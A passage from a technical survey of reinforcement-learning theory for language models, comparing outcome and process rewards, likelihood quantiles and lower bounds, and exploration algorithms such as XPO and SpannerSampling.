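$$\pi_w(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) = \frac{\exp\langle w, \phi(x, y_{1:h})\rangle}{\sum_{a} \exp\langle w, \phi(x, y_{1:h-1}, a)\rangle},$$

where the sum runs over all $k$ tokens. The feature map $\phi$ turns a prefix into a vector of length at most 1. Training changes only the weights $w$, which is like freezing a neural network except for its last layer.

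Let $y^\star(x)$ be the single correct response to prompt $x$. The margin condition requires some weight vector $w^\star$ of length 1 that scores the correct next token above every alternative $a$ by at least $\gamma$:

$$\langle w^\star, \phi(x, y^\star_{1:h})\rangle \;\ge\; \langle w^\star, \phi(x, y^\star_{1:h-1}, a)\rangle + \gamma .$$

The condition applies only to correct prefixes. When it holds, a model with weights $Rw^\star$ writes the correct response with probability at least $1 - Hk\,e^{-R\gamma}$. This bound is about 99% for $H = 20$, $k = 10$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $R = 990$.

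A small margin makes learning harder because the weight vector can encode more unrelated facts. If each fact needs a weight of $\gamma$ on its own feature, a vector of length 1 can encode $1/\gamma^2$ facts, and the learner may have to discover them all.

### Updates that need a success

The training method is REINFORCE, the simplest form of policy gradient. At each step the learner draws a prompt $x_t$, produces a response $y_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ of 1 or 0, and updates the weights with learning rate $\eta_t$:

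$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t\, r_t\, \nabla \log \pi_{w_t}(y_t \mid x_t).$$

After a failure, $r_t = 0$ and the weights stay the same. After a success, $y_t$ is the correct response, so the update is exactly the step that supervised training would take on that example. Outcome training is therefore supervised learning in which the learner must guess each label before using it. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability $\alpha$, the first useful update takes $1/\alpha$ attempts on average. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the first 100,000 attempts all fail with probability about 0.9.

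Widely used algorithms have the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and multiplies each response's update by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. *LatentRevise* (2026) points out that every advantage is zero if every response in the group fails. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and groups of 16, this happens in 98% of groups. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts that stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable.

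A different advantage formula could change the weights after a failure, but a failure rules out only one response, as in the search for the hidden string. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that no such formula improves the rate if the learner can rely only on the margin condition.

### From successes to accuracy

The number of successes the learner needs hardly depends on the length of the response. The weights start at zero, at squared distance $R^2$ from the target $Rw^\star$, where $R$ is $1/\gamma$ times a logarithmic factor. Each update after a success reduces the squared distance by at least a constant times $1 - \pi_{w_t}(y^\star \mid x_t)$, the model's remaining error on that prompt, apart from a negligible term. Because the squared distance can't fall below zero, the remaining errors summed over all successful attempts come to at most about $1/\gamma^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

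If every attempt succeeds with probability at least $\alpha$, the errors over all $T$ prompts, including those where the attempt failed, sum to at most about $1/(\alpha\gamma^2)$. A model picked at random from the training run then has an average error of

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma^2\, T}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms.

This argument uses a learning rate that shrinks when the gradient is large, $\eta_t = 1/(4 + 2\|\nabla \log \pi_{w_t}\|)$. With a constant rate of $1/(2H)$, the bound grows by a factor of $H$, because the curvature of the log-likelihood can increase with the length of the response. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already used normalised gradients to remove the same factor from next-token training.

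In this analysis, the base model's only role is to generate the attempts. In practice, the model being trained usually generates them, and the guarantee is then weaker. After a polynomial number of steps, the trained model is nearly certain to answer correctly on a share of prompts at least as large as the base model's average success rate, minus a small allowance. If that rate was 30%, the guarantee would hold even if the trained model answered 30% of the prompts correctly almost every time and had not improved on the others.

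### The likelihood quantile

The probability $\alpha$ differs between prompts. A learner with a target error of $\varepsilon$ can afford to fail on a share of prompts close to $\varepsilon$, so it can give up on the ones where success is least likely. Its cost then depends on the hardest prompt that it still has to solve. The likelihood quantile of a base model $\pi_0$ measures how hard that prompt is:

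$$\mathrm{LQ}(\varepsilon) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \in [0,1] : \mathbb P_x\big(\pi_0(y^\star(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\big) \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

Suppose the responses are again strings of twenty digits. The base model writes the correct string with probability 0.3 on 90% of prompts, 0.001 on 8%, and $10^{-20}$ on the remaining 2%, the same as for random digits. For a target error of 0.2, the learner can ignore the hardest 10% of prompts, so $\mathrm{LQ}(0.2) = 0.3$. For a target of 0.05, it can ignore the hardest 2% but must solve some of the 8%, so $\mathrm{LQ}(0.05) = 0.001$. For a target of 0.01, it must solve some of the hardest 2%, so $\mathrm{LQ}(0.01) = 10^{-20}$.

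Chen and colleagues describe the same curve as a function of $N$, called the coverage profile. When each prompt has one correct response, the coverage profile at $N$ is the share of prompts on which the base model's likelihood of giving that response is at most $1/N$. In the example, it is 10% at $N = 1{,}000$ and 2% at $N = 10{,}000$. They prove that if a learner draws on the order of $N$ responses per prompt and keeps the best, its error is of the same order as the coverage profile at $N$.

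They also show that the average training loss can be a poor predictor of this error. In the example, the average of $-\log \pi_0(y^\star \mid x)$ is 2.56, and the hardest 2% of prompts contribute more than a third of it. A general bound that uses only this average gives about $4 \times 10^{22}$ samples per prompt to bring the error down to 0.05, although a few thousand are enough.

### One attempt per prompt or several

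For their first bound, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu allow one reward query per prompt. The learner takes half of its attempts from the base model and fills the other half with random tokens, so that no response has a probability below $k^{-H}/2$. To reach an average error of $\varepsilon$, it needs

$$q = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{m}{\gamma^2\,\varepsilon}\right), \qquad m = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{LQ}(\varepsilon)},\, k^H\right).$$

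Several queries per prompt are cheaper. The learner first tries a response from the model in training. If that response is wrong, the learner draws up to $m$ attempts from the mixture of base model and random tokens, and stops at the first success. The number of queries falls to

$$q = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{m + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

and the learner uses about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ different prompts. The factor $1/\varepsilon$ no longer multiplies $m$, because the learner pays for the long search only when the current model fails. Over the whole run this happens about $1/\gamma^2$ times, up to logarithms, and the other prompts cost only a query or two each.

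The table applies both bounds to the twenty-digit example with $\gamma = 0.01$, omitting constants and logarithms. It also evaluates the quantile at error $\varepsilon$, although the theorems use a somewhat smaller error.

| Target error | Likelihood quantile | One query per prompt | Several queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | $1.7 \times 10^5$ | $8 \times 10^4$ |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | $2 \times 10^8$ | $10^7$ |
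| 0.01 | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{24}$ |

Between the last two rows, the target error falls by a factor of five and the number of reward queries needed rises by a factor of about $10^{17}$. The base model's average success rate therefore doesn't measure most of its usefulness for training. Removing the hardest 2% of prompts would barely change that rate, but it would make the last row similar to the one above it.

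Many practical algorithms also reweight each update by the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability under the policy that generated it, and clip this ratio to between $1/\zeta$ and $\zeta$. This reweighting multiplies the bounds by at most $\zeta^2$ and leaves their dependence on the base model unchanged.

### A lower bound for every learner

Theorem 10 shows that no other method can do much better in the worst case. It covers every learner that has access to the base model and queries rewards for responses to randomly drawn prompts. The learner can choose each query based on earlier rewards and return any prediction rule. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the barrier computational, although the theorem also allows the learner unlimited computation.

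The theorem holds for every margin $\gamma$ below $1/H$, every $\alpha$ between $k^{-H}$ and $1/2$, and all sufficiently small errors $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^\star$, provided that the feature vectors have at least $k/\gamma^2$ dimensions. There is then a base model with

$$\mathrm{LQ}(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \varepsilon \ge \varepsilon^\star, \\ k^{-H} & \text{if } \varepsilon < \varepsilon^\star, \end{cases}$$

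and a feature map for which every learner faces some problem that requires

$$q = \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^2\, \mathrm{LQ}(\varepsilon)}\right)$$

reward queries and on the order of $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ prompts. The quantile here belongs to an error slightly above $\varepsilon$. The hidden logarithms include a factor of $\log_k(1/\mathrm{LQ})$, which equals $H$ when the base model guesses blindly. The bound in that case is really about $k^H/(H\gamma^2)$, still exponential in $H$.

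As an example of the hard problem, take $H = 20$, $k = 10$, $\gamma = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon^\star = 0.02$. Nearly 98% of the time, the learner draws one of 833 common prompts. The correct response to each is three random digits followed by seventeen ones, so there are 1,000 candidates. Nearly 2% of the time, it draws one of about 125 rare prompts, where all twenty digits are random. The base model has the right format but no other information, so it picks evenly among the 1,000 candidates for a common prompt and among all $10^{20}$ strings for a rare one. A small remaining share of prompts has only two candidates each and is included to make the learner see enough different prompts.

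Each prompt has its own features for its random digits, so solving one prompt reveals nothing about another. The vector $w^\star$ puts a weight of $\gamma$ on the feature for each correct digit, which creates the required margin. Because $w^\star$ has length 1, it can have at most 10,000 such weights. The proof uses a quarter of them for common prompts and a quarter for rare ones. A common prompt needs three weights and a rare one needs twenty, so there are 833 common prompts and 125 rare ones.

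If a prompt has $M$ equally likely candidates and the learner has queried $l$ of them, its final answer is wrong with probability at least $(M - l - 1)/M$. To bring the overall error below 0.01, the learner has to solve about half of the rare prompts, which takes about $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ queries per rare prompt on average, or $6 \times 10^{21}$ in total. To bring it below 0.05, the learner can ignore the rare prompts but still needs about 780,000 queries for the common ones.

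A learner limited to one query per prompt faces a lower bound larger by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, which matches the first upper bound up to logarithmic factors. If its query on a rare prompt fails, such a learner has to wait for that prompt to come up again before it can try another answer.

### The base-model barrier

Suppose that supervised pre-training on $n$ examples, each a prompt with its correct response, produced the base model. Each example then works like a successful attempt, so the earlier bound applies with $\alpha = 1$ and $T = n$. With the adaptive learning rate, the base model's average error is $1/(\gamma^2 n)$, up to logarithmic factors. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and a million examples, this is about 0.01.

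An average error of 0.01 bounds the likelihood quantile only at larger errors. At most 2% of prompts can have a likelihood of $1/2$ or less, because more would push the average error above 0.01. Hence $\mathrm{LQ}(0.02) \ge 1/2$, and outcome training can reach an error of 0.02 with few reward queries, but this doesn't help because the base model's error is already lower.

Below 0.01 there is no such guarantee. The base model may be perfect on 99% of prompts and guess at random on the other 1%, in which case $\mathrm{LQ}(0.005) = k^{-H}$. Halving the error can then take on the order of $k^H/\gamma^2$ reward queries, or $10^{24}$ in the running example. A second million labelled examples would also halve the error. Outcome training therefore faces a base-model barrier. It needs relatively few reward queries to get down to roughly the error that pre-training has already reached, but the number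 needed to go lower can be exponential in $H$.

The barrier depends on how the errors are spread. If the base model gave every correct response a probability of 0.99, its average error would also be 0.01, but almost every attempt would succeed and outcome training could remove the remaining errors quickly.

Theorem 12 shows that, in the worst case, a better pre-training algorithm cannot avoid concentrated errors of this kind if its output is a linear model of the type defined above. For every such algorithm, there is a problem with margin $\gamma$ on which $\mathrm{LQ}(\varepsilon) \le k^{-H}$ unless $n$ is at least of order $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$. With that many examples, ordinary supervised training already reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$.

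In the problem behind this theorem, the correct response to each prompt is either all ones or all twos, and a coin flip decides which. The features depend only on the prompt and the latest token, and the feature vector for every token from 3 to $k$ lies halfway between those for 1 and 2. If a linear model gives tokens 1 and 2 the scores $a$ and $b$, it has to give every other token the score $(a+b)/2$. It follows that

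$$\pi_w(1 \mid x)\;\pi_w(2 \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

Over $H$ tokens, the probabilities of the two candidate responses multiply to at most $k^{-2H}$, so at least one of them is $k^{-H}$ or less. If a prompt was missing from the training data, the model does not depend on that prompt's coin flip, so the unlikely candidate is correct half the time. The proof makes some prompts so rare that a share of order $1/(\gamma^2 n)$ is missing.

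The problem behind Theorem 12 is hard because the base model is restricted to be linear, not because the data lack information about the candidates. A base model that first picks at random between two linear models, one that favours ones and one that favours twos, gives each candidate a probability close to $1/2$, so two queries per prompt are enough on average.

The problem behind Theorem 10 gives a barrier without this restriction, but at an error lower by a factor of about $H$. It can include on the order of $1/(H\gamma^2)$ prompts with fully random responses. If such a prompt is missing from the training data, no base model of any form can assign its correct response a probability above $k^{-H}$ on average.

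### Rewards for correct prefixes

Process rewards remove the exponential cost. Let $r^\star(x, y_{1:h})$ be the checker's score, 1 or 0, for the first $h$ tokens. The learner can now use the correct part of a failed response:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^\star(x_t, y_{1:h})\, \nabla \log \pi_{w_t}(y_h \mid x_t, y_{1:h-1}).$$

A response whose first mistake is at token 8 still contributes seven supervised token updates.

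The checker also makes the search much shorter. As before, the learner first tries a full response from the current model. If that fails, it builds the correct response from left to right. At each position it draws candidate tokens, half from the base model and half at random, until the checker accepts one.

The relevant property of the base model is now the token-level likelihood quantile, $\mathrm{LQ}_{\mathrm{tok}}(\varepsilon)$. It uses the lowest probability that the base model gives to any correct next token after a correct prefix, instead of the probability of the whole correct response. The earlier base model, with a probability of 0.5 per correct digit, rarely writes a whole string of twenty correctly, but its token-level quantile is 0.5. A model that guesses at random has a token-level quantile of $1/k$ at any length.

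Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the learner reaches an average error of $\varepsilon$ with

$$q = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H \min\big(1/\mathrm{LQ}_{\mathrm{tok}}(\varepsilon),\, k\big)}{\gamma^2} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries. In the worst case, the requirement falls from $(k^H + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to $(Hk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$, up to logarithms. In the running example with a target error of 0.01, this is a fall from $10^{24}$ queries to about 3 million.

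With either kind of reward, training needs roughly $1/\gamma^2$ correct responses that the current model can't write. Finding each one takes up to $k^H$ queries with outcome rewards and about $Hk$ with process rewards, as in the earlier search for a hidden string one digit at a time. The theorem's search draws tokens at random and may repeat them, so for strings of twenty digits it allows up to 80 draws per digit, while a systematic search needs at most ten.

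Better pre-training can make reward queries unnecessary. In a special case where every position is equally hard, pre-training with a constant learning rate needs on the order of $H/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples. Following it with process-reward training reduces this to $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples but adds about $(H + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ queries. Pre-training with the adaptive learning rate reaches the same error with $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples and no queries.

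The theorem assumes exact step rewards from a checker that accepts every correct prefix and rejects every incorrect one. Learned step rewards are less reliable. In an experiment in *VeriGate* (2026), training on them raised the predicted reward quickly, but verified correctness barely changed.

### A synthetic test

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran both kinds of training on artificial data. The responses have $H = 128$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k = 32$, and the prompts come from a mixture with 32 centres. The prompt and the previous token determine each correct token, so a linear model with 2,048 features can represent the task. They trained the base model for 1,000 steps on batches of 256 labelled examples.

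After pre-training, the base model gave the correct response a likelihood below $10^{-12}$ at four of the 32 centres. Policy-gradient training then ran for 4,000 steps from the base model's weights, with 1,024 responses per step sampled from the model being trained. Under outcome rewards, the average likelihood at those four centres stayed at zero, while the model improved at centres where the likelihood started larger. The overall test error fell at first and then levelled off. Under process rewards, the likelihood at the four centres rose, and the test error kept falling.

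The result of training on outcomes matches a simple count. The run scored about 4.1 million responses. If all centres are equally common, about 512,000 of these were attempts at the four hard ones, and the chance that any of them succeeded was below one in a million, unless learning at the easier centres made success more likely. The experiment therefore also shows that, on this task, learning at the easier centres did not help enough with the hard ones. The theory does not settle whether such learning helps, because its lower bound uses prompts with nothing in common.

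The run that scored every prefix received more feedback than the outcome run, with up to 128 rewards per response. But 128 times as many outcome queries would not have changed the result, because the expected number of successes at the hard centres would still have been below 0.0001.

### What the linear model leaves out

Frozen features limit how much training on one prompt can improve the model's responses to another. A full neural network also changes its features during training, so success on easier prompts may raise the likelihood of correct responses to harder ones. The likelihood quantile does not capture these gains because it is measured on the base model before training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which outcome training worked best on problems that the model could solve, but not reliably. If solving those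 problems makes harder ones solvable, a learner may need fewer reward queries than the base model's likelihoods suggest.

Assuming a single correct response exaggerates the difficulty of many real tasks. A mathematics checker usually compares only the final answer, so it accepts many solutions, and the relevant likelihood is their total probability. For example, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that ends its response with a random guess is right once in 1,000 times on average, however long the response is. Lucky guesses also make the update less like supervised learning, because it then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

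The analysis assumes that a reward of 1 always marks the correct response, and noisy rewards would make learning harder. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one incorrect response in 10,000, and the model writes a correct response once in a million attempts. About 99% of the rewarded responses would then be wrong, and each would move the weights in the wrong direction. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave noisy responses and tasks without a margin as open problems.

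## Few reward queries but long computation

If earlier scores already predict the reward of a new response, querying that reward adds no information. Foster and colleagues show that the number of reward queries, $q$, can therefore be much smaller than the number of calls to their sampling oracle, $T_{\mathrm{samp}}$. In their setting, $q$ can stay small for any base model, but $T_{\mathrm{samp}}$ depends on how often the base model already produces good responses.

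### Two oracles and a regularised objective

Each call to the oracle returns a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, together with a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, of length at most 1. The learner does not know the features of a response until it has drawn it. The weak oracle draws only from the base model $\pi_0$. The strong oracle draws from any policy that the learner names in the linear softmax class,

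$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle / \beta\big).$$

Foster and colleagues' algorithms use only the weak oracle, while their lower bounds hold even for learners with the strong one.

The learner maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

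The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses from $\pi$. The best policy, $\pi^\star_\beta$, multiplies the base model's probabilities by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales them to sum to 1. If the reward is linear in the features, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta^\star, \phi(x,y) \rangle$, this policy belongs to the class.

What Foster and colleagues call the coverage coefficient is the trajectory concentrability of $\pi^\star_\beta$, with the base model as the data policy:

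$$C_{\mathrm{traj}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. The coefficient depends on the worst prompt, whereas the likelihood quantile lets the learner give up on some of them.

Whether a rare response is worth finding depends on the penalty strength $\beta$. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the base model writes the good one with probability $10^{-12}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy raises that probability by a factor of only $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the base model is already nearly optimal. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor can be as large as $e^{50}$, so the best policy writes the good response almost every time, and $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is about $10^{12}$.

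### Ten features and one rare response

In this example, $d = 10$, $\beta = 0.02$, and there is a single prompt. The base model nearly always writes one of eleven common responses, all equally likely. One has all its features equal to 0, and each of the other ten has a 1 in a different feature and zeros elsewhere. With probability $10^{-12}$, the base model writes a twelfth response, whose features all equal $1/\sqrt{10}$. The reward is the sum of the features divided by $\sqrt{10}$, so the common responses earn 0 or 0.32 and the rare one earns 1.

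Without noise, eleven reward queries determine $\theta^\star$, and the learner needs about 33 draws on average to see all the common responses. After that it needs no more reward queries, because it can compute the reward of any response from its features. It can also work out which features would give the highest reward. But it does not know which string of tokens has those features, so with the weak oracle it has to keep drawing until the base model generates the rare response. That takes $10^{12}$ draws on average, or 32 years at a thousand draws a second.

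With the strong oracle, the learner could request a draw from $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ and receive the rare response 99.9% of the time, but this only moves the computation into the oracle. Foster and colleagues point out that $\pi_\theta$ may have no comparable token-by-token form even when the base model generates one token at a time. Producing one draw from $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ by filtering would again take about $10^{12}$ draws from the base model.

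### Passive exploration and a bonus for novelty

Online DPO queries the reward of every response it draws. In each round, the learner fits $\theta$ by least squares so that differences in $\langle \theta, \phi \rangle$ match the observed differences in reward. It then draws two responses from $\pi_\theta$ and queries both rewards. The fit is easy to compute, but the exploration is passive, because nothing directs the learner towards responses it has not seen. If every response so far earned 0, the fitted policy stays at the base model, and the next two responses are drawn from the base model again.

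Xie, Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that online DPO can need on the order of $\min(C_{\mathrm{traj}}, e^{R_{\max}/\beta})$ reward queries, even when the number of features is fixed. Online DPO needs fewer in the ten-feature example, where the common responses reveal everything about the rare one, but only because it gets its draws from the strong oracle.

Their alternative, XPO (exploratory preference optimization), adds a bonus to the same fit. For responses $y_i$ that came from the base model, the learner minimises

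$$\text{squared error} \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The second term pushes the learner towards other responses by lowering the probability of those the base model usually generates. XPO needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reward queries however poor the coverage, ignoring logarithms and powers of $R_{\max}$. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 10,000 queries.

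The bonus makes the fit hard to compute. The squared error is convex in $\theta$, so any local minimum is global. But $\log \pi_\theta$ is concave, because it is a linear function minus the logarithm of a normalising sum, and the sum of a convex and a concave function can have many local minima. Foster and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for this minimisation, even when there are few possible responses.

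### A hidden response in a hidden direction

Foster and colleagues prove that no cleverer algorithm can make the number of draws independent of coverage. Let $Y$ be the number of possible responses, which is $k^H$ for text, and let $R_{\max} = 1$. Suppose an algorithm reaches a fixed accuracy on every problem whose coverage coefficient is at most $C$. On some problem, it must then make either at least $Y/8$ reward queries, which amounts to brute force, or

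$$T_{\mathrm{samp}} \;\ge\; c\,\min\!\big\{\, C,\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2} \,\big\}$$

sampling calls, where $c$ is a constant. The last term drops out when $d \ge \beta^{-3}$. The middle one reflects the cap on $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, which can never exceed $e^{1/\beta}$ here.

The hard problem has one prompt. The base model generates a null response with probability $1-p$, a hidden response $y^\star$ with probability $p$, and no other response. The feature vector of $y^\star$ is a hidden unit vector $\theta^\star$, and all other responses have zero features. Only $y^\star$ earns a reward.

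A single draw of $y^\star$ ends the search, because the learner can identify it from its features without a reward query. Until the learner finds $y^\star$, every draw returns the null response and every reward query returns 0, so neither guides the search. A guessed reward query finds $y^\star$ with probability at most $1/(Y-1)$, and a draw from the base model finds it with probability $p$.

The learner can also search for $y^\star$ with the strong oracle. Sampling from $\pi_\theta$ multiplies the odds of drawing $y^\star$ by $\exp(\langle \theta, \theta^\star \rangle/\beta)$, which would help greatly if $\theta$ pointed towards $\theta^\star$. In high dimensions, however, a guessed direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one. The inner product exceeds $\beta$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2 d/2}$, and otherwise the odds rise by a factor of at most $e$. Each strong call therefore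 finds $y^\star$ with probability of order $p + e^{-\beta^2 d/2}$. A learner that makes far fewer calls than the reciprocal of this probability usually sees only null responses, in which case its final policy does not depend on $y^\star$.

The proof sets $p$ to the larger of $1/C$ and $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$. This keeps the penalty for moving all the probability to $y^\star$, which is $\beta\log(1/p)$, at or below half of the reward. If $y^\star$ were much rarer, a learner could ignore it and still be close to the regularised optimum.

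With $\beta = 0.02$ and $d = 125{,}000$, both exponentials equal $e^{25}$, or about $7 \times 10^{10}$. With $d = 10$, the last exponential is $e^{0.002}$ and the bound is vacuous. It must be, because the strong oracle solves the ten-feature example almost immediately.

The oracle returns features but not the probability of the response, which a real language model would also provide. Foster and colleagues expect a lower bound to be harder to prove if the learner sees these probabilities, and they do not resolve that case.

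### SpannerSampling

The algorithm SpannerSampling separates drawing a response from paying for its reward. It works with pairs of responses to the same prompt, whose difference in features is $v = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$. The novelty of a pair is

$$\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i v_i v_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the pairs scored so far and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Novelty is high if few scored pairs differ in the same direction. *Representation-Based Exploration* applies a similar measure to large models, *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) taking the features from the model's hidden states.

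In the first phase, the learner draws pairs of responses from the base model for each prompt. When the novelty of a pair exceeds a threshold $\nu$, the learner queries the rewards of both responses, adds the pair to $\Sigma$ and moves on to the next prompt. It discards all other pairs without querying their rewards. The scored pairs form the spanner that gives the algorithm its name.

The spanner stays small however many pairs the learner draws. Each addition to the spanner multiplies the determinant of the $d \times d$ matrix $\Sigma$ by more than $1 + \nu^2$, but when features have bounded length, this determinant grows only polynomially in the number of additions. The number of additions is therefore at most about $d/\nu^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This lets the learner draw a number of pairs per prompt proportional to $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, which is enough to find the directions that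 matter for the best policy.

The second phase fills in what the spanner missed. In each round, the learner

1. fits $\theta$ by least squares to all the reward differences collected so far;
2. takes a new prompt $x$ and draws a comparison response $y'$ from the base model;
3. draws a second response $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, where $\hat r = \langle\theta, v\rangle$ if the novelty of the pair is at most $\nu$, and $\hat r = 0$ otherwise;
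4. asks for both rewards and adds the pair to the data.

At the end, it returns the policy of a randomly chosen round.

Step 3 uses rejection sampling. The learner draws responses from the base model, accepts each with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, and stops at the first one accepted. A poor estimate of $\theta$ could greatly overrate some response that the base model produces once in $10^{20}$ draws, and the learner would then keep drawing until that response appeared. The rule for novel pairs prevents this by setting $\hat r$ to zero, which treats unfamiliar responses as no better than $y'$. For familiar pairs, the threshold $\nu$ is low enough that $\hat r$ differs from the true reward difference by at most $\beta$, which changes the weight $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ by a factor of at most $e$. For nearly all prompts and comparison responses, the policy in step 3 then produces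 no response more than $2e^2 C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ times as often as the base model does, so the learner needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ draws per round.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best regularised value, SpannerSampling needs

$$q = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}^2\, d^2}{\beta \min(\varepsilon, \beta)}\right), \qquad T_{\mathrm{samp}} = \tilde O\!\left(C_{\mathrm{traj}}\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\; q^2\right).$$

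$q$ does not depend on coverage, and $T_{\mathrm{samp}}$ depends on it linearly, as in the lower bound. For errors below $\beta$, $q$ grows like $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for XPO. The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which limits the loss in value to about the squared prediction error divided by $\beta$. If the feedback is comparisons instead of scores, $q$ gains a factor exponential in $R_{\max}$.

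The other factors in $T_{\mathrm{samp}}$ are large. In the ten-feature example with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the formulas give about 250,000 reward queries and $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ draws, ignoring constants and logarithms, although eleven queries and $10^{12}$ draws are enough for that problem. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial can be improved.

SpannerSampling's final policy still produces each answer by rejection sampling from the base model, which takes on the order of $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ draws. In the example, each answer takes about $10^{12}$ draws, after training as well as during it. The learner can train a policy from the class to imitate the final one, a step that Foster and colleagues use in another proof, but sampling from that policy requires the strong oracle.

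### Learners that cannot choose which draws to score

Foster and colleagues call a learner proper if every response it scores is a fresh draw from some $\pi_\theta$ in the class. A proper learner may sample other responses to inspect their features, but it can't select the novel ones and query only their rewards. Online DPO and XPO are proper, as is any method that changes the training loss and then scores unfiltered samples from the trained policy.

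Their theorem about such learners assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this assumption, when $R_{\max} = 1$, no proper learner can both use a number of reward queries polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and run in time polynomial in $d$, $e^{1/\beta}$ and $1/\varepsilon$. SpannerSampling meets both bounds, because $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The theorem holds even if the learner is given the probability of each response it draws.

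The proof encodes a logic problem in the features. Each non-null response represents a clause, which is a short list of variables with required values, and $\theta$ represents an assignment of values to all the variables. The policy $\pi_\theta$ produces the null response almost every time unless $\theta$ satisfies a large share of the clauses. A proper learner therefore wastes nearly all its reward queries on the null response until it finds a good assignment. Under the hypothesis, even solving this problem approximately is hard. SpannerSampling instead samples from the base model and discards null responses without querying their rewards.

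If the hypothesis holds, the theorem implies that XPO has no efficient implementation for linear softmax policies. In 2026, however, OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false, as Moon reported, so the theorem no longer supports that conclusion.

### Searching token by token

The lower bound treats a response as a single choice. A language model makes $H$ choices, and each may be much less surprising than the whole. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient,

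$$C_{\mathrm{tok}} = \max_{h}\; \sup_{x,\, a_{1:h}} \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1})}{\pi_0(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1})},$$

where $a_h$ is the token at position $h$. If the best response has 40 tokens and the base model gives each correct one a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-12}$. Then $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is about $10^{12}$, but $C_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is only 2, provided that no other prefix has a worse ratio.

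Their algorithm MTSS (multi-turn SpannerSampling) works backwards from the last token. At each position it fits a softmax policy for the next token and collects a small set of informative prefixes, much as SpannerSampling collects pairs. It uses rewards only for complete responses, but it also needs to be able to continue from prefixes it chooses. It makes a number of reward queries polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$, and a number of sampling calls polynomial in $q$ and $C_{\mathrm{tok}}$. Neither number depends on $k$, so a step can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof. The polynomials are much worse than those of SpannerSampling, and Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept.

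The guarantee needs a stronger form of realizability. The best policy must be a linear softmax at every token, and a linear reward does not ensure this. Let $s$ be a prefix, $sa$ the same prefix with token $a$ added, and

$$F(s) = \beta \log \mathbb E_{\pi_0}\!\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big], \qquad \pi^\star_\beta(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{(F(sa) - F(s))/\beta},$$

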